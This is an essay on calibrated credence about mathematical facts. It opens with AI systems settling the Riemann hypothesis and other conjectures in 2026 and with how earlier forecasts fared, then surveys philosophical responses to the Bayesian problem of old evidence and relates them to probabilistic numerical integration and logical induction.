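AI resolved three famous mathematical problems in 2026, so we can now check what people believed about them beforehand. As Adamczewski recounts, OpenAI announced on May 20 that an AI had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On July 19 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that several independent mathematicians verified it. His November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof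 checkers.

Around the end of 2024, 63 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a combined forecast of 92 percent on the question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true, if it is proved by 2100?* If it is proved true, that forecast's penalty would be 0.0064, which is excellent for a single question.

The Metaculus forecast is conditional on someone settling the hypothesis, so it is compatible with a somewhat higher credence in the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. A single zero off that line would refute it, so it might be easier to settle if it is false than if it is true. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.95 that it is true, and expects someone to settle it by 2100 with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The forecaster's credence that it is true, given that someone settles it by then, is 0.475/(0.475 +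 0.04), or about 0.92.

Forecasts of when a solution would come did much worse:

- Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a prediction market, at one point gave 29 percent to this happening before 2027.
- CoinRithm, which collects prices from such markets, listed a 41.9 percent chance that an AI would resolve the Riemann hypothesis before 2035.
- A small market on the question *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put 86 percent on "no proof", although it required publication in a prestigious journal, which takes time.

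People could evidently be confident and right about the hypothesis while greatly overestimating how long a proof would take. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra underestimated the time needed when it predicted that it would settle most of its own list within weeks. These timing errors are not direct evidence about the quality of credences in mathematical statements.

The Jacobian conjecture shows why a credence should be attached to a precise statement, since a single credence in "the Jacobian conjecture" hides differences between its cases. The conjecture says that if a map is given by polynomials in several variables, and the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. The counterexample uses three variables, and adding variables that the map leaves unchanged extends it to any larger number. MathWorld notes that the two-variable case is still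 open for complex numbers. If the conjecture held for three variables, it would also hold for two, so even before the counterexample was found, coherence required at least as much credence in the two-variable case as in the three-variable case.

Calling the two failed statements conjectures suggests that people expected them to be true, but it doesn't give a probability to score. Someone who had assigned a credence of 0.92 to each of the three problems would have an average penalty of 0.57, compared with 0.25 for assigning 0.5 to each. If credences of 0.92 were calibrated and the problems independent, two or more of the three would fail only about 2 percent of the time.

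This is still weak evidence of overconfidence. Three cases are too few to show whether mathematicians are well calibrated, and these three are not a random sample. They are famous conjectures that AI managed to settle, and two were refuted by counterexamples, which may tend to be found sooner than proofs. Most of the conjectures that mathematicians believed with equal confidence in 2025 are not in the sample because nobody has settled them.

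### Testing a general-purpose credence

Nobody has yet shown that a single reasoner can give calibrated credences about discrete facts in general. The models are now good at working out answers, and their disagreements and ratings partly predict where they will fail. But the experiments on programs mostly measure whether answers are exactly right, and the largest set of probabilities about open problems was very overconfident.

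Adamczewski's conjectures would allow a better test. Each is stated in Lean, and a model settles it by proving either the statement or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 with a budget of $50 each, and Adamczewski expects that the best models could settle about 216 with $200. Researchers could first ask a model for its credence that each conjecture is true, giving it too little time to look for a proof, and score these credences as the conjectures were settled. The settled conjectures would still be the easier ones, so it would help to score those that took $5 separately from those that took $150. If the credences were well calibrated for the first group and badly calibrated for the second, there would be little reason to trust them for the conjectures that remained unsettled.

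Programs avoid the problem of missing answers, because researchers can choose ones that halt and run them. They could ask a model for the probability that the output exceeds some number, or that it is even, rather than for the exact output. They could ask for an immediate answer, then ask the same model again after one minute and ten minutes of reasoning. The later credences should be more accurate, but they shouldn't differ from the earlier ones in a predictable direction. If immediate credences of 0.6 rose to 0.8 on average after ten minutes, they should have been 0.8 instead.

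The test should mix programs, conjectures and logical formulas, and check calibration within each group, so that underconfidence about programs doesn't mask overconfidence about conjectures.

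## Whether finishing a computation counts as learning evidence

When a computer evaluates exp(−sin²(3x) − x²) at x = 0.5, it gets about 0.288. A probabilistic numerical method updates on that value just as a physicist updates on an instrument reading. But the physicist could not have deduced the reading from what she already knew, whereas the formula alone determines the value 0.288. A reasoner who knew every consequence of the formula would already have had credence 1 in that value, so conditionalizing on it would change nothing.

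When the computer displays 0.288, someone who was already certain of f(0.5) can learn only whether the computer is working. The display gives information about the integral only to someone who was unsure of f(0.5), so treating the evidence as a physical event, the computer displaying 0.288, doesn't explain how a person who knows the formula can be unsure. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar puzzle since 1980.

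### Mercury's orbit

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, moves slightly with each orbit. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Newton's theory could not explain a small part of this movement, about 43 arcseconds per century by later measurements. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity gives this amount. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (Fleisher 2021) cites historical surveys suggesting that scientists considered this result the most important support for the theory.

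The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesian rules seem to give it no weight at all. Let T be Einstein's theory and E the known movement of the perihelion. Bayes' theorem gives

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E).

Einstein already knew E, so P(E) = 1 and P(E given T) = 1. The formula then reduces to P(T given E) = P(T), which is known as the problem of old evidence.

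Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) separates two questions. The first is why a physicist who has accepted general relativity for years still regards Mercury's orbit as good evidence for it. A natural answer is that the orbit would have raised the physicist's credence in the theory if they hadn't known about it, though this answer requires specifying what their other credences would have been. The second question is how Einstein's confidence in the theory could rise in 1915. The same answer doesn't work for this question, because Einstein already knew about the orbit when his confidence rose.

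### Learning that a theory entails the evidence

Garber answers that Einstein learned in 1915 that T entails E. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as it thought of T, so Garber attributes the problem to the assumption of omniscience. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

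Raising P(E given T) to 1 can't model Einstein's discovery, because it was already 1 and no credence would change. Garber instead adds X to the reasoner's language as an atomic sentence, so the probability function doesn't depend on X's internal structure. T, E and X can then be true or false in any of eight combinations, and coherence alone allows X to have any credence. X behaves like an entailment once a further rule gives probability 0 to the combination in which T and X are true but E is false.

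Suppose Einstein's credence in T is 0.2, and he gives X, the claim that T entails E, probability 0.5 if T is true and 0.1 if it is false. His credence in X is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Learning X raises his credence in T to 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. Learning that X is false would instead have lowered it to about 0.12.

Everything depends on the two likelihoods, 0.5 and 0.1. Other values give very different results:

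| P(X given T) | P(X given not T) | Credence in T after learning X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Garber's rules permit all three rows. The further rule doesn't help to choose among them, because when E is certain, every combination in which E is false already has probability 0. Garber proved that for almost any starting credences in T and X, there are infinitely many permitted probability functions on which learning X raises the credence in T. In his own example, it rises from 0.4 to 0.75. But if the correlation between T and X in that example is reversed, the function still obeys the rules, and learning X lowers the credence in T to 0.05. Garber shows that learning X can support T, and leaves historians to check whether Einstein's credences were such that it did.

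Physics gives sensible reasons for likelihoods like those in the first row. A false theory of gravity could give almost any value for the movement of the perihelion, and Einstein's 1913 theory gave only 18 arcseconds. The true theory would be more likely to give 43, though not certain to, since unseen matter near the sun might have caused part of the movement. Garber's rules don't require anyone to take these reasons into account.

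### Likelihoods in numerical integration

In numerical integration, a computed value such as f(1) = 1 has the same role as X. It follows from a known formula, but the method treats it as unknown until the computer evaluates it. Unlike in the case of X, a Gaussian process fixes the likelihoods.

A Wiener prior with scale 1 for a function f known to be 0 at x = 0 implies that if the integral of f from 0 to 1 is *i*, then f(1) is normally distributed with mean 1.5*i* and standard deviation 0.5. This gives the likelihood of any computed value of f(1) for every possible integral. If the computer finds that f(1) = 1, as it would for x², that result is about 1.65 times as probable if the integral is 2/3 as it is if the integral is 1/3. After this result, the posterior for the integral has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.29.

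The true integral of x² is 1/3, so the likelihoods favor the wrong value here, although the error bar is wide enough to include the right one. Someone had to choose the Wiener prior, just as someone has to choose Garber's 0.5 and 0.1. But one choice of covariance function fixes the likelihoods for every evaluation point and every possible integral, whereas Garber's reasoner needs a new pair for each theorem. We can also test the choice of covariance function on a thousand integrals with known answers, which we can't do for Einstein's likelihoods.

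Glymour agreed with an early version of Garber's proposal that discovering a logical connection was what mattered. However, he thought the interesting question was what kind of connection makes evidence relevant, and that credences were at best a by-product. Numerical integration partly supports him, because the covariance function describes how the integrand's values at different points are connected, and the credences follow from that description.

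### Attempts to repair Garber's solution

Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that Garber's reasoner still has to know too much logic. It needn't be certain of X, but it must give credence 1 to every tautology in its language, including extremely complicated ones. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of truth values makes the negation true. Garber's reasoner must therefore recognize at once that certain formulas are unsatisfiable, even though a good solver may need hours to prove it.

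John Earman objected in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that Garber had changed the question from whether Mercury's orbit supports the theory to how a theorem about the orbit could. Earman, like Richard Jeffrey before him, also looked for conditions under which learning X must raise the probability of T. In the simplest case, Einstein is certain that T entails either E or its negation. T cannot be true if it entails the negation of a known fact, so T can be true only if X is, and P(T given X) = P(T)/P(X). If P(T) is 0.2 and P(X) is 0.4, learning X raises the probability of T to 0.5. But a scientist who hasn't done the calculation may think T could entail neither E nor its negation, and the result then needs a further assumption about how probable T is if it entails neither.

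In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced entailment with the looser claim that T adequately explains E, and allowed for a rival theory that might also explain it. Suppose Einstein's credence in T would be 0.6 if only T explained the orbit, 0.4 if both theories did, 0.2 if neither did and 0.1 if only the rival did. His credence must then be between 0.4 and 0.6 after he learns that T explains the orbit, or between 0.1 and 0.2 after he learns that it doesn't. So the discovery supports T however likely the rival is to explain the orbit. The argument is neat, but assuming this ordering of the four credences is very close to assuming the conclusion.

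Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, combined Garber's approach with the idea of imagining that the evidence is unknown. Suppose that, with the orbit set aside, Einstein has credence 0.2 in T and 0.3 in X, and considers them independent. The observed orbit is certain if T is true and entails it, and otherwise has probability 0.2. Once he takes the orbit into account, his credence in T is 0.35 if he is unsure of X and 0.56 if he has learned it. Garber's two likelihoods are no longer free choices, because the other numbers fix them at 0.68 and 0.30 given the orbit. One objection is that Einstein did know about the orbit, so it is unclear why the credences he would have had without that knowledge should explain a change in his actual credences.

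Later work has not settled the matter. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that Sprenger's solution and Hartmann and Fitelson's are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) that no Garber-style solution can work, and that ordinary Bayesian methods already provide a simple solution to the problem of old evidence.

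Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, agree that nobody has a definitive solution. They propose that a theory gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known evidence. Suppose a theory T has credence 1 if it is the only way and 0.1 otherwise. If our credence that it is the only way rises from 0.1 to 0.4, our credence in T rises from 0.19 to 0.46.

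Hartmann and Fitelson's conditions determine only whether the credence in T rises, not by how much. An engineer deciding whether to stop a computation also needs to know the amount.

### Personal possibility

Garber added sentences to the reasoner's language, but Hacking had already suggested in 1967 changing which possibilities count instead. On his view, something is personally possible for someone who doesn't know it is false. Pettigrew develops this into a full theory, where a world is personally possible until the person rules it out by observing, calculating or thinking. The arguments from sure losses and from accuracy then use only these worlds. They require a person's credence in each claim to be a weighted average of its truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) across the worlds still possible for that person, with the same weights for every claim.

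Suppose someone has credences in three claims, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". If they haven't noticed this, they treat eight worlds as possible and can assign the three claims any credences. Noticing it leaves four worlds, and their credence in C must then be at least as high as their credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they also learn that A and B can't both be true, three worlds remain and their credence in C must equal the sum. The laws of probability therefore constrain their credences more tightly as they learn how the claims are logically related.

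Pettigrew's rules for updating cover two kinds of learning. If a person already has a credence in the claim they learn, they should conditionalize on it. They can also rule out worlds without learning any claim they had a credence in. Suppose, for example, that the weights are 2/12 for the world where A and B are both true, 1/12 where only A is, 6/12 where only B is and 3/12 where neither is. The credences in A, B and "A or B" are then 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. If a truth table shows that A and B can't both be true, the person removes the first world and scales up the other weights. The credences become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Pettigrew calls this superconditioning and shows that planning to update in any other way allows a sure loss.

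Even so, Pettigrew needs Garber's X to handle the Mercury case. If Einstein has credences only in T and E, learning that T entails E rules out the world where T is true and E is false. That world already had weight 0, so his credence in T doesn't change. With X included, his credence in T can rise, but whether it does depends on the weights, which Pettigrew's rules leave open, as Garber's do.

Haim Gaifman (2004) suggested a different restriction, under which a reasoner has credences in a limited set of sentences and respects the logical connections it can establish among them. The reasoner may have different credences in two equivalent sentences until it proves them equivalent. Pettigrew sees no need to confine all of a person's reasoning to such a restricted language.

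Pettigrew uses a theorem of I. J. Good's to explain why a theory that excuses ignorance need not excuse laziness. The theorem says that a person who will use free information properly should never expect it to make their decisions worse. Reasoning isn't free, so a person is irrational not to do it only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The earlier bettor, for whom knowing a digit of π was worth 0.15, may therefore remain ignorant of it if computing it costs more. Pettigrew adds that a reasoner with no computing costs ought to know all of logic, but not necessarily every empirical fact, since observation would still have a cost.

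### Between too much logic and too little

Skipper and Bjerring argue in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that Garber demands too much logic and Hacking too little. Hacking places no limits on what can be personally possible, so someone could fail to draw the most obvious conclusion and still count as rational. The natural compromise, requiring every world to respect obvious inferences, brings back full logical omniscience. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so any world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false must violate at least one step, and is therefore ruled out.

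Their solution limits what a person can work out but doesn't restrict what worlds can be like. A person with *n* reasoning steps available can apply simple rules up to *n* times. If B follows from A within *n* steps, a person with credence 0.7 in A can reach a credence of at least 0.7 in B by reasoning, but needn't have it already. This captures the difference between an easy inference and a hard one. But it doesn't solve the problem of old evidence, because reasoning in their model adds conclusions to worlds without changing how probable each world is. If Einstein derives X, X becomes true in all of his worlds, but his credence in T stays the same unless he can also derive T.

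Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects to theories that rely on what might be true for a person. Suppose someone has apparently treated rain and snow as incompatible, but gives rain a probability of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" 3/4. One can always say that the person thought both might happen, so nobody ever breaks the rules. Pettigrew replies that ruling out worlds and forming credences are separate processes. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and would break the rules if a lapse left them with credence 0.5 in it. Dogramaci prefers to require certainty only about claims that people have considered, or ought to have considered, and are in a position to know.

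Staffel and De Bona (2024), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, extend the idea of personal possibility by allowing people to learn logical claims that turn out to be false. This matters for computations because a program can have a bug and a person can make a mistake in a proof.

### Fragmented credences

Another approach drops the assumption that a person has a single set of credences. Many people can't name a country whose name contains three u's, but agree at once when asked whether Uruguay is one. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent a state of mind as a family of credence functions, one for each choice the person might face. A person can then have high credence that Uruguay is such a country when answering the yes-or-no question, but not when trying to name one.

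Fleisher applies fragmentation, the idea that a mind is divided into compartments, to the problem of old evidence. A scientist can assess a theory using a compartment that doesn't include the orbit of Mercury, even though another compartment does. Fleisher argues that Garber's solution and the solution of imagining the evidence away already depend on something like this, and that their additional assumptions only cause problems. The compartments may be deliberate as well as a result of poor memory.

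Numerical software that hides the formula from its statistical part is fragmented by design in this sense. On Fleisher's view, even an ideal reasoner might use this arrangement, so it looks more reasonable than it did to Seidenfeld and colleagues. But someone still has to decide what goes into each fragment.

In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz argues that existing fragmentation models are too crude. A chess player may be able to combine two or three facts about a position but not seven or eight, and the models Schwarz knows of don't explain this. He also doubts that a player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves is imagining an impossible position in which the move is safe. The player knows every relevant fact but hasn't put them together in a form that helps in choosing a move.

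This describes numerical integration well, because each evaluation puts a little of the information in the formula into a form the reasoner can use. On this account, finishing a computation provides no new information about the world but can still justify acting differently. Schwarz offers no rule for how large the change should be, and isn't sure that a simple general theory of such failures exists.

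### Old evidence in a logical inductor

A logical inductor assigns X a price, as it does other sentences. The price can rise before anyone proves X, and traders can bet on a connection between X and T. The reasoner therefore doesn't need the problem-specific language that Garber's theory requires, or a list of the worlds it has ruled out. But the logical induction criterion gives no formula for how much the price of T should change when a proof of X appears.

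Garrabrant and colleagues list the use of old evidence among their open problems and give Mercury's orbit as the example. In their algorithm, a new trader's starting stake depends only on its place in the list. Trader number 1,000, entering on day 1,000, gets the same stake whether its strategy would have predicted every result of the previous 999 days correctly or got them all wrong. It can gain more influence only through new bets.

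This is less damaging than it sounds, because other traders can use the old results. One of them could search through short theories every day and bet on whichever best fits everything published so far. If that trader is already rich when it finds a good theory, prices will respond quickly. But no such trader is guaranteed to be rich by any particular date.

### Values a program has already produced

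Old evidence also arises in numerical work, when someone thinks of a hypothesis after seeing the values. Suppose a slow program has returned 3, 8, 15 and 24 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its user then wonders whether the output is a quadratic function of the input. Exactly one quadratic passes through the first three values, and it gives 24 for the fourth. Suppose the user's credence in a quadratic, based on everything except the fourth value, is 0.1, and that if the function is not quadratic, 24 was one of twenty equally likely results. The value 24 is then twenty times as probable if the function is quadratic, which raises the credence to 0.69. If the user instead gives the known value probability 1 under both hypotheses, as in Glymour's calculation, the credence stays at 0.1.

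Almost no statistician would accept 0.1. Statisticians routinely ask how probable the data are under each model, even when they already have the data. Choosing the scale of a Wiener prior by maximum likelihood does the same, because it uses values the computer has already produced. This is the answer in which we imagine not having the evidence, and it works here because the probability of the values under each model doesn't depend on what the user knows. But a user who made up the hypothesis to fit all four values can't count the fourth as a further success. Garber says the same of a theory built specifically to explain a known fact.

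Numerical practice therefore avoids Glymour's calculation by starting with a credence below 1 in each value, but it doesn't solve his problem in general. It assumes that a reasoner who knows the formula may start this way. Hacking and Pettigrew provide the best defense of that assumption, since on their view other values of f(0.5) remain personally possible until the reasoner works it out. Their view also suggests how much of the formula a method may ignore, which the laws of probability leave open. By Pettigrew's standard, a method should ignore an easily noticed fact, such as the bounds that sin² puts on the earlier integral, only if using it would take more effort than it is worth.

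If finishing a computation counts as learning evidence, numerical methods can supply testable likelihoods, which Garber's and Pettigrew's rules do not. They can do this because many integrals have known answers and a prior connects one value to another. Einstein had no comparable collection of gravitational theories from which to learn how often a false one gives 43 arcseconds.
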